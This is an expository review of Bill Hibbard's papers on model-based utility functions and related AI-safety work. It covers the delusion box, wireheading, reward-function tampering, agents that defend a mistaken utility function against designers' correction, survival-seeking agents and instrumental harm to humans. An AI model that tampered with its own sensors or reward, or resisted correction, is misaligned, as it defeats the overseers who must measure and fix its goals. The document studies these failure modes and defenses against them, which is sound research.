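# Bill Hibbard's papers on model-based utility functions and AI safety

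## Background: Hibbard's early proposal and the self-delusion problem (2001–2011)

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote a series of mathematical papers between 2011 and 2015 on how to design artificial intelligence that is both very powerful and safe. The papers study idealised agents that learn how their surroundings behave and then act to maximise a number, the utility, over time. A rule called the utility function computes this number, which its designers intend to be high when things go well for people. Hibbard worried that an agent might raise the number by tampering with its own senses without improving the world, or by changing the world in ways that hurt people.

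According to a 2018 profile in On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, Hibbard joined the Space Science and Engineering Center in 1978 and stayed for 26 years. He was the principal author of Vis5D, an open-source program that animates atmospheric data in three dimensions. He had been interested in artificial intelligence since the mid-1960s, and in 2002 he published a book about it, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He retired in 2004 to work full time on the ethics and politics of AI.

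### The happiness proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer-graphics newsletter, Hibbard (2001) condensed a draft of the book. He began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and need interpretation, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in its own. He proposed giving machines emotions instead, in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into a far more intelligent machine as its basic values, so that human happiness rewarded its behaviour and human unhappiness punished it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards. Because a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from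 the deaths of unhappy people, Hibbard took as his model a mother's love, which values each child.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the scheme would be fatal. In May 2003 he wrote to a mailing list that a vast number of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine, and that it would appear to work until it had the power to build them. Hibbard (2003) replied there that intelligence means having a simulation model of the world. He argued that a mind with such a model would come to connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love of its mother. His reply relied on the machine's model of the world, as his 2012 designs would, but it only predicted what any intelligent mind would do and did not give a mechanism.

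The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that quoted the column and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) objected by email that any recogniser good enough for a super-intelligence would read faces better than humans and would not mistake a smiley-face for a human face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that Yudkowsky's assumptions were contradictory because they required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

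Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused the ability to tell two pictures apart with the ability to judge which pictures count as smiles. The machine can tell the two pictures apart, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote on 12 June, because their pixels differ. But the pixels don't contain the information about whether a picture counts as a smile. That information has to come from the training examples, which leave the question open. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calculated that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of examples fits a huge number of these sortings. He illustrated the point with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and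 those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

More intelligence would not repair such a mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) had written in an earlier message that nobody gives the machine its code to review and return if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." This answers the charge of contradiction, since a machine can know that a smiley is not a face and still have a value function that scores it as one. The argument shows that good performance in training does not guarantee against such errors, which is a serious problem in a machine with that much power. It does not show that a trained recogniser would go wrong on smileys in particular.

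On 7 June, Hibbard (2006) repudiated hard-wired recognition and pointed to a 2004 paper in which he had replaced it with two simultaneous learning processes. One continually learns to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other learns how to behave, with the happiness recognised by the first as its reward. He kept long-term human happiness as the basic value. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine that could mass-produce smiles could also mass-produce agreement, for instance by making tiny loudspeakers that broadcast approval.

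Six years later Hibbard conceded a different error. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying *humans* to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but thought his admission had made it moot. The admission is close to Yudkowsky's claim in *Magical Categories* that a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile would, once strong enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard credited the general point to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who work on the mathematical theory of agents.

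### The agent framework and AIXI

In that theory, at each time step the agent sends an action to its environment and the environment sends back an observation. The history is the full record of actions and observations, and the utility function assigns each history a number from 0 to 1. To decide what to do, the agent considers each available action, the observations that might follow, the actions it could take after those, and so on. It weights these possible futures by their probability, discounts later utility, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

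Write *a* for an action, *o* for an observation, *h* for the history so far and *u*(*h*) for its utility. Let ρ(*o* | *ha*) be the probability of observing *o* after taking action *a* with history *h*, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount per time step. Two equations then define value:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

The first defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it may lead to. The second defines the value of a history as its current utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent picks the action with the largest v(ha). With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 today, and the total can never exceed 10, even if the agent runs forever. Other authors weight the future differently, for example by counting every step equally up to a fixed horizon, but the choice makes little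 difference to the arguments below.

The equations don't specify where *u* and ρ come from. AIXI, Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, specifies both. Its utility *u* is a reward, a number included in each observation, which makes AIXI a reinforcement-learning agent. It derives its probabilities ρ from every computer program that could be the environment, meaning every program that outputs the observations received so far when given the actions taken so far. A program of *n* bits gets the weight 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. For example, a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Each new observation eliminates the programs that would have output something else.

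No computer can run AIXI exactly. The sum covers infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will produce its next output or go on computing for ever (Turing's halting problem). Theorists study AIXI anyway because it is a limiting case. If the ideal agent misbehaves, the cause cannot be a lack of intelligence, which was the point Hibbard and Yudkowsky had disagreed on. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that he would have liked to use AIXI as his example, but introducing it would have taken far too much space.

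### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made an argument of this kind in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-11) in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. They imagined a device called the delusion box that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. The box runs a program on each observation before it reaches the agent, and the agent supplies that program with its latest action. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The box represents the real possibility that a capable agent will get control of its own sensors or of the hardware that delivers its reward.

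A reinforcement-learning agent can maximize its reward by programming the delusion box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and let all other information through. This works because reward is part of the agent's observation. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called this a precise analogue of a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its brain. The usual name for such behaviour, wireheading, comes from the wire that carried the current.

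Will the agent actually do it, given that it cannot be sure the box is there? Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward per step that it can earn honestly. Suppose it tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent gets 1 at every step, and if not, it gets at worst nothing, so trying is worth at least P. Now suppose it refuses. If the box exists, the agent earns r, and if not, it earns at best a perfect 1, so refusing is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The box is certain to win once the first figure exceeds the second:

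P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r)

If r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that puts the probability of the box at 0.75 can expect a reward of at least 0.75 from using it, but at most 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 from acting honestly. A higher honest reward raises the threshold (to about 0.91 when r = 0.9), but the threshold reaches 1 only if the honest reward is perfect. Otherwise, an agent sufficiently sure of the box will use it.

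Both bounds favour not trying the box. The argument assumes that the agent gets no reward if it tries the box and finds none, and perfect rewards if it abstains and there was none. If a failed attempt loses no reward, even a small P should be enough for the agent to try. The assumption about P itself is more delicate. The agent does not know at the outset that part of its action goes to a box, and Ring and Orseau simply assume that it has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument needs. They offer "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs, and Hibbard, too, calls the arguments incomplete as proofs.

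Removing reward does not solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that pursues a fixed goal, whose value halves with every step of delay. The agent detects success through its observations, so it can have the box produce the observations that signal success. If achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent does better using the box as soon as P exceeds 2^−7, which is less than one per cent. An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations will have the box send it something monotonous. Of the four kinds of agent they examined, only one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box regularly, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from a signal it has written for itself. Hibbard's 2001 machine lacks this protection because its reward depends on what a recogniser sees, and a box could keep showing the recogniser happy faces.

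Ring and Orseau gave a reason to doubt that a self-deluded agent would be harmless. In the second half of the paper, they placed the agent's code inside the environment, where other things can alter or delete it. In a simplified case, the only program that can replace the agent's is a "simpleton" that earns no reward. With the box switched on, reward is 1 for as long as the original code survives and 0 otherwise, so the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. They suggested that the goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to reach safety.

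Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, a paper for the same conference, objected to reward-seeking agents on broader grounds. Such an agent's only goal is to maximise expected reward, whatever the people who set up the rewards intended. Humans don't share that goal, so an advanced agent of this type will often act in ways that conflict with ours. Dewey proposed instead an agent that starts out uncertain about which utility function is right. Its designers specify what counts as evidence on the question, and the agent learns the function and maximises it. A reward-seeking agent can gain reward without serving human purposes by using a delusion box. It can also do so without any false observations, by changing people so that they give rewards more readily, which is the error Hibbard later found in his own proposal.

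### Hibbard's papers in order

Hibbard had two papers at AGI-11, *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* and *Societies of Intelligent Agents*, and gave a short workshop talk on the end of rough equality of intelligence, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his own work. He did not speak about self-delusion at the conference. The first paper measures an agent's intelligence by the hardest set of environments it can master in a series of increasingly difficult sets. It belongs to a line of work on formal measures of intelligence that he began in 2009 and resumed with Samuel Alexander in 2021.

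Hibbard answered Ring, Orseau and Dewey in *Model-based Utility Functions*, published in May 2012 in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world rather than directly from its observations. The table lists it with his other main writings on AI safety and on measuring intelligence.

| Date | Work | Venue |
|---|---|---|
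| February 2001 | *Super-intelligent Machines* | *Computer Graphics* (column) |
| 2002 | *Super-Intelligent Machines* | Book, Kluwer Academic/Plenum |
| 2004 | *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* | AAAI Fall Symposium |
| January 2008 | *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* | *Journal of Evolution & Technology* |
| March 2009 | *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* | AGI-09 |
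| September 2009 | *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* |
| August 2011 | *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*; *Societies of Intelligent Agents* | AGI-11 |
| May 2012 | *Model-based Utility Functions* | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* |
| 2012 | *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*; *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* | AGI-12 |
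| August 2014 | *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* | AGI-14 |
| November 2014, revised 2015 | *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* | Free online book |
| January 2015 | *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* | AAAI-15 Workshop on AI and Ethics |
| January 2021 | *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (with Samuel Alexander) | *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* |

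## Model-based utility functions and later work on reward tampering (2012 onward)

Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* to the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in September 2011, the month after Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box. He looked for a remedy for self-delusion in his own motives. While he was writing, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he judged from his mental model of the house that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he had a motive to keep the model accurate. He proposed that an artificial agent should likewise compute its utility from a learned model of its environment.

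### From history to model to utility

The agent first learns an environment model, the program that best explains its history. Hibbard allowed these programs to make random choices, so that a single program can represent a partly unpredictable world. For a program *q*, let P(*h* | *q*) be the probability that *q* produces the observations in the history *h*, given the agent's actions. Let ρ(*q*) be the weight that *q* has in advance, which halves with every extra bit, as in AIXI. The agent's model is then

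λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise would produce that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would produce it with probability 0.125. The two fit almost equally well, so the agent adopts the coin program if it is even one bit shorter. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one found by a limited search.

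The agent then computes utility from the model's internal state, meaning the values that the program keeps track of, whether or not the agent can observe them. Several internal histories *z* may be compatible with what the agent has seen. The designer's rule u_q(*h*, *z*) scores each of them from 0 to 1, and the agent averages the scores:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the agent's model gives a probability of 0.7 that he is healthy, the utility is 0.7. The agent gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a healthy John Smith, provided its model includes that the agent made the picture. The agent can learn this because its history records its actions as well as its observations.

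The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. If the environment is completely known, as in chess, the designer can program the model in from the start. Hibbard conceded that no one can define a model-based utility function if nothing is known about the environment. He placed the physical world between these extremes. In that case, the designer describes the target in advance, perhaps with a name, an address and some photographs, and an algorithm searches the learned model for something that matches the description. If nothing matches, the agent fails or continues learning. Hibbard assumed that such matching algorithms would be available and did not discuss how they would work.

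### An agent that must match what it cannot see

In place of a general proof, Hibbard offered two small examples. The first has three true/false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step *r* takes the value that *s* had one step earlier, and *v* takes the value that *r* had. The new value of *s* is true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true one step earlier, and false otherwise. This last rule holds with probability 0.99, and the rest of the time *s* gets the opposite value. As long as the rule holds, the variables repeat every seven steps (1 stands for true), unless all three start out false:

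| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r* (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *v* (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent sees *s* and *v*. At each step, it guesses the value of the variable it cannot see, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct. It also has a delusion box, a switch that lets it replace both observations with values it chooses.

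During a training period, the agent acts only to learn, and it has enough evidence to discover the hidden variable. Two true/false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a seven-step cycle. When the agent blinds itself for a few steps and then looks again, the sequence has usually kept its place, so something outside the agent must be storing the position. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values, and only his rules reproduced the cycle. In the resulting model, *r* is the only thing that fits the description "the variable that the agent cannot see".

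In Proposition 3, Hibbard states that this agent will not use the switch. He argues in the proof that blinding makes its estimates of *r* less accurate. He does not calculate the loss of accuracy, but it follows from his rules. Because *r* copies the previous value of *s*, an agent that saw *s* one step ago knows *r* and matches it with probability 1. If it blinded itself at that step, it has to infer *s* from the values of *r* and *v* one step further back, which it knows, and the inference is right with probability 0.99. For example, if it blinds itself at step 4 in the table, it knows that *r* was 0 and *v* was 1 at step 3, so it infers that *s* is 1 at step 4 and guesses that *r* will be 1 at step 5.

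One self-blinded step therefore lowers the chance of matching at the next step from 1 to 0.99. A second blind step in a row also lowers it by 0.01, a third lowers it by about 0.02, and the chance eventually falls to 0.5. Since faked observations earn this agent nothing, even a loss of 0.01 means it is better off not blinding itself.

But the loss comes entirely from the randomness in the world. It equals the rule's failure rate, so if the rule never failed, a blinded agent could match every time by counting through the cycle. Hibbard acknowledged that once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic world, it places no extra value on further observation. Such an agent would be indifferent to using the delusion box.

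### An agent that predicts what it can see

In the second example, the agent can observe the variable its utility depends on, *s*. The value of *s* stays fixed for four steps, counted by two hidden variables, and then the environment draws a new value at random. At each step the agent picks a value, and it gets a utility of 1 if *s* has that value at the next step. An agent that observes *s* can predict it on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so Hibbard calculates its average utility as (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that leaves the delusion box on permanently averages 0.5.

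The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees *s* at each step before it picks a value. In the paper's framework, the agent acts first and observes afterwards, so it would have an even chance on two steps in four and would average 0.75. That is still higher than 0.5, so the correction does not affect the comparison.

A larger gap in the example is that Hibbard compared only observing *s* at every step with never observing it. The value of *s* does not change between draws, and the agent knows from its model when the next draw will come, so it needs to observe *s* only once every four steps, when the new value appears. It can switch the delusion box on for the other three steps and lose nothing, whether it acts or observes first in each step. The result therefore rules out permanent delusion, but not an agent that deludes itself most of the time.

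Hibbard argued that agents of this type will not delude themselves because they need sharper estimates of the state of the environment to maximise utility. That is true of his two agents because they gain utility by guessing correctly, but it does not follow for every model-based utility function. Suppose again that the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to John Smith being healthy. If it checks, it has a 70 per cent chance of finding him healthy, with a utility of 1, and a 30 per cent chance of finding him ill, with a utility of 0, so its expected utility is 0.7 whether or not it checks. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent can use the answer, for instance by calling a doctor. The averaging formula does remove the direct gain from faking an observation, as long as the model correctly accounts for the faking.

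### Changing the utility function

An agent that has no reason to fake its observations might still rewrite its utility function so that every history scores 1. Hibbard examined this possibility by letting the agent choose, at each step, both an action and the policy that will make its choices from then on. He states in Proposition 4 that the agent will keep its existing policy, along with its utility function.

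The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy would be strictly better. The value of an action is an average over the observations that may follow, so the other policy must be strictly better after at least one of them. The current utility function gives the history reached at that point the same score under both policies, so the score cancels. The other policy must therefore choose a better action at that point than the original policy does. This contradicts the definition of the original policy, which always chooses the action with the highest value.

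For Proposition 4, Hibbard assumed a constant discount rate, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proposition does not depend on a model-based utility function. In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife. He uses the model to predict that future, but he rejects the drug because he judges the prediction by his present values. Proposition 4 relies on the same reasoning, which would protect other kinds of utility function as well.

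Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this protection holds. They imagined a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, entering the command is optimal. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if it will always follow its present policy. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it does not enter the command because it foresees that its modified self would stop trying to win.

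Proposition 4 establishes only that one of the optimal policies never modifies itself, and Everitt and colleagues pointed out that the same is true of the ignorant agent. Hibbard required a modification to be a strict improvement, so his agent makes no change when there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues dropped this requirement and proved that whichever optimal policy a realistic agent starts with, any policy it switches to will act just as well by the original utility function. They assumed that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Their theorem also does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report false wins, which is the same problem as the delusion box. A realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a good one, so it will resist designers who try to correct it.

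### Utility functions that reward delusion

A utility function can depend on the state of the world and still give an agent an incentive to delude itself. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accepted Hibbard's case for utility based on the environment's state, but noted that the full state includes the condition of the agent's sensors. A function that scores each state by the reward the sensors would report gives its highest score to a world in which the sensors are stuck at the maximum. The incentive disappears if utility depends only on the rest of the state. Hibbard told them privately that his functions were different in spirit from theirs, though they thought a similar argument applied to both.

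They thought the main drawback of his approach was that people must write the utility function by hand, in terms of an internal representation they may be unable to read. They proposed instead an agent that learns the function from rewards, with a restriction on what it may do to the evidence. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 that losing at chess is worth −1 and 1/3 that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the restriction, the agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report +1. That evidence would make it certain that losing is good, so it expects a value of 1 from this plan.

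Everitt and Hutter allowed an action only if the probabilities the agent assigns to the rewards it will observe match those implied by its beliefs about utility. A sensor fixed to always report +1 would do so with certainty, but the agent's beliefs about utility give +1 a probability of only 1/3, so the agent may not fix the sensor this way. Losing is then worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward, while under most settings the restriction left only honest states to choose from. The proof covers an agent that acts once. It also requires the two sets of probabilities to agree wherever the sensor is honest, and how to guarantee that remained an open question.

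### Reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues brought these ideas into one scheme in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent tampers with its reward *function* when it interferes with the program that computes its reward, or with the human feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the function's *input* when it supplies false information about the world, as with the delusion box. They credited Hibbard with one of their two solutions to input tampering, belief-based rewards, which are computed from what the agent believes about the world, but noted that he had shown this to work only in specific cases.

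To generalise beyond individual cases, they drew causal diagrams with arrows from the agent's actions to everything those actions affect, and from there to its reward. The agent can have a motive to influence something only if it lies on a path from an action to the reward. In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. An ordinary reward-seeking agent covers the lens with pictures and looks towards the goal. But the agent began with a clear lens and can clear it again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict the agent's future observations. A reward computed from the model's beliefs about where the diamonds are can favour moving the real ones.

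Everitt and colleagues attached conditions to this solution. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, but different models may encode the same belief differently. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). Retraining the model without changing the reward function would then reverse the agent's preferences. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent its model from being updated. An agent that plans as if its current model will always guide its actions has no such motive, provided the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

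Belief-based rewards do not stop an agent from rewriting the reward function itself. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues combined them with a design that judges every plan by the current reward function, much as the agent in Proposition 4 does. The combined design still requires someone to choose a good reward function. If the function gives some state a high score by mistake, the agent can go to that state without tampering with anything. Reward hacking is the broader term for getting unintended reward by any means, as when a language model passes a coding test without solving the problem. Such behaviour shows that the incentive Hibbard worried about is real, but it does not test his way of removing it, because nobody gave the language model a utility function computed from an explicit model of its environment.

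### The matching problem

Hibbard's design depends on the link between the designer's description and the learned model. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he acknowledged that any learned model is an approximation and that its errors become errors in the utility function. In his 2013 note, he treated such errors as a minor worry because an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters first. He gave the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. But a model can predict perfectly and still contain nothing that corresponds to the designer's idea of health.

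John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, and those things are part of their own picture of the world. The problem is to find what, if anything, corresponds to them in the environment or in another agent's model. Asking people is not enough. Wentworth imagined a machine that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way in an obscure corner that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks the two about equally.

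*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from a situation similar to the delusion box. A machine learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The predictor may contain information about this tampering, and the problem is to extract it. The Alignment Research Center, for which the three wrote, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which Hibbard's design also requires.

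In Hibbard's first example, the mapping was easy because the model contained exactly one unseen variable. A model of the physical world might contain one variable for John Smith's health and another for whether he looks healthy on camera. If the designers check the mapping only against cases they can see, either variable may seem correct. An agent whose utility depended on the second variable would have good reason to tamper with the camera, even if its model of the world were perfect and its utility function were computed from that model.

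ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that would make a model's answers accurately reflect the information it has. In one round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also published further approaches, each with one or two counterexamples that the writer expected to defeat it.

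## The two AGI-12 papers: learning human values and testing designs in simulation (2012)

Even if an agent could find John Smith's health in its model, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give his health relative to everything else people care about. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposed that the agent learn this from people. The paper appeared at the Fifth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12), held in Oxford from 8 to 11 December 2012.

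The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather computing power. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only aim is to compute pi may destroy humanity to remove threats and get more hardware. Hibbard called such steps unintended instrumental actions rather than drives or goals, because a utility-maximizing agent has no motive apart from its utility function. It takes resources from people only if doing so raises its utility. If its utility rises with human health and well-being, it has no reason to act in ways that lower them on balance.

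Writing down such a utility function is the hard part. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had surveyed the psychological literature and concluded that people cannot accurately write down their own values. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard drew hope from translation software, which worked poorly when linguists wrote the rules and better when it learned statistically from large samples of real language. But learning human values this well would take a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values.

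The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, gave the paper its Turing Prize. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, explained that the name honoured the centenary of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The prize is separate from the better-known Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives each year.

### An agent that only learns

Hibbard tried to break the circle by dividing the work between two agents. A learning agent watches the world and produces an environment model, and an acting agent later uses the model to choose actions. The learning agent consists only of the earlier paper's formula for the best program, applied to the history *h*₀ that it has watched and with a heavier penalty on length:

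λ(h₀) = the program q that maximises P(h₀ | q) · 4^−|q|

Here |*q*| is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit now divides its weight by four. The programs have finite memory, so P(*h*₀ | *q*) can be calculated for any of them.

Proposition 1 states that a computer can find the best program in a finite time. The proof uses a lookup table, a program that stores every observation in the history and outputs each one at the right step. The table reproduces the history with certainty, so if it is *n* bits long, its score is 1 × 4^−n. Any longer program has a weight below 4^−n and reproduces the history with probability at most 1, so it scores lower. The search can therefore stop at *n* bits. That still leaves about two million candidates for a 20-bit table and about 2.5 × 10^30 for a 100-bit one. Hibbard claimed only that the search is finite, and he called for practical versions.

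A good model has to predict the effects of an agent's actions, so the history must include such actions. Because it would be unsafe to let the learning agent act, Hibbard proposed that many "surrogate" AIs of human-level intelligence act instead, talking with people while the learning agent watches. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each surrogate interacts with one person and does not communicate with the other surrogates, so none can build a model of human society.

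In Proposition 2, Hibbard states that the learning agent will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. His proof treats the score in the formula as the agent's utility and the report as its only action. The history is complete before the agent computes its report, so no report can raise the score by changing the history. The agent also makes no predictions about the future, so it cannot foresee what people will do with the model.

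The proof covers an agent that maximises the formula exactly. A real system would be a trained approximation, and the proof does not show that such a system would only search for a good model. The proof also covers only a single report. Hibbard wanted the acting agent to relearn its model from time to time, and by then earlier models would have affected the history, so the agent searching for a model would no longer be only an observer. Each new search would still gain nothing from having shaped the history, because the history it had to fit would already be fixed.

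A more serious assumption is that the surrogates are already safe, since they have to converse with everyone at a human level before any AI has learned human values. Human-level AI should be easier to control than superhuman AI, and a surrogate that knows only one person cannot plan to manipulate a whole society, but these points reduce the circularity without removing it. Keeping the surrogates apart also gives less protection if they are copies of one program, because a fault in that program would affect millions of conversations even if the surrogates never communicated. And since the surrogates act only at a human level, the history contains no examples of what a much more capable agent can do, so the acting agent would have to extrapolate the effects of its own most powerful actions.

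### Present-day people as judges

The acting agent obtains its utility function by questioning the models of individual people in its environment model, through the same channels that the surrogates used with the real people. It asks each modelled person to rate a possible future from 0 to 1, and averages over the answers that the model allows. This lets people judge a huge number of cases that they would never think of when writing down their values.

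Hibbard first considered asking the people in each future to rate their own lives. He rejected this because the agent could raise the ratings by changing the people, the same error he had found in his 2001 proposal. For example, if a drug made everyone content with anything, people who had taken it might rate their lives at 1, while people today, shown the same future, might rate it at 0.1. An agent that used the future people's ratings would hand out the drug.

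He therefore made present-day people the judges. The agent runs two copies of the model, one set in the present and one in the future. It relays sights and sounds from the future to the modelled person in the present, who can explore that future before rating it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the result a three-argument utility function because it depends on three histories: the one from which the agent learned its model, the one that determines whose values count, and the one being evaluated.

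The list of people is fixed for a similar reason. Otherwise, if two people each rated a future at 0.5, the agent could raise the average to 0.9 by creating eight more people who rate everything at 1. In the book, a person who has died stays on the list with a rating of 0. If the agent removed the dead instead, it could raise the average of two ratings, 0.9 and 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.9 by causing the second person's death. With the rating of 0, that death lowers the average to 0.45.

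Before averaging the ratings, Hibbard passed each one through a function *f* that rises ever more slowly:

u = (1/N) · Σ f(rating of each person), for N people

He did not specify *f*, but ln(1 + *x*) has the right shape. With this function, ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 score (0.642 + 0.095)/2 = 0.369, while two ratings of 0.5 score 0.405, so the agent prefers the equal outcome even though the plain average is 0.5 in both cases. The function helps the worst off only mildly, since a small gain for the least satisfied person counts at most twice as much as the same gain for the most satisfied. A future that 90 per cent of people rate at 0.8 and the rest rate at 0 scores 0.529, while one that everyone rates at 0.65 scores only 0.501. A more sharply curved function would protect the minority better.

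In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard considered counting only the lowest rating, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls. He decided against it partly because one person whom nothing could satisfy would prevent the agent from improving its score. The book compares limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 with the principle of one person, one vote. The comparison is loose, because a person whose ratings all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 affects the plain average only a fifth as much as one who uses the whole scale.

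### Would such an agent avoid extinction?

Hibbard argued that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the agent's utility function will do the same. He concluded that no unintended instrumental action will cause extinction, or anything else that a large majority of people abhor.

Although human extinction gets a low rating, the agent maximises expected utility, so it will risk extinction if the likely gain is large enough. Suppose utility is now 0.6 per step, and a new technology would raise it to 0.7 but has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, which scores 0. The expected utility of going ahead is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the agent goes ahead, as it would at any risk below about 14 per cent. Hibbard's argument does work against the example of the machine that computes pi, which destroys humanity as a means to something else, because an agent with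 his utility function would lose nearly all its utility by doing that.

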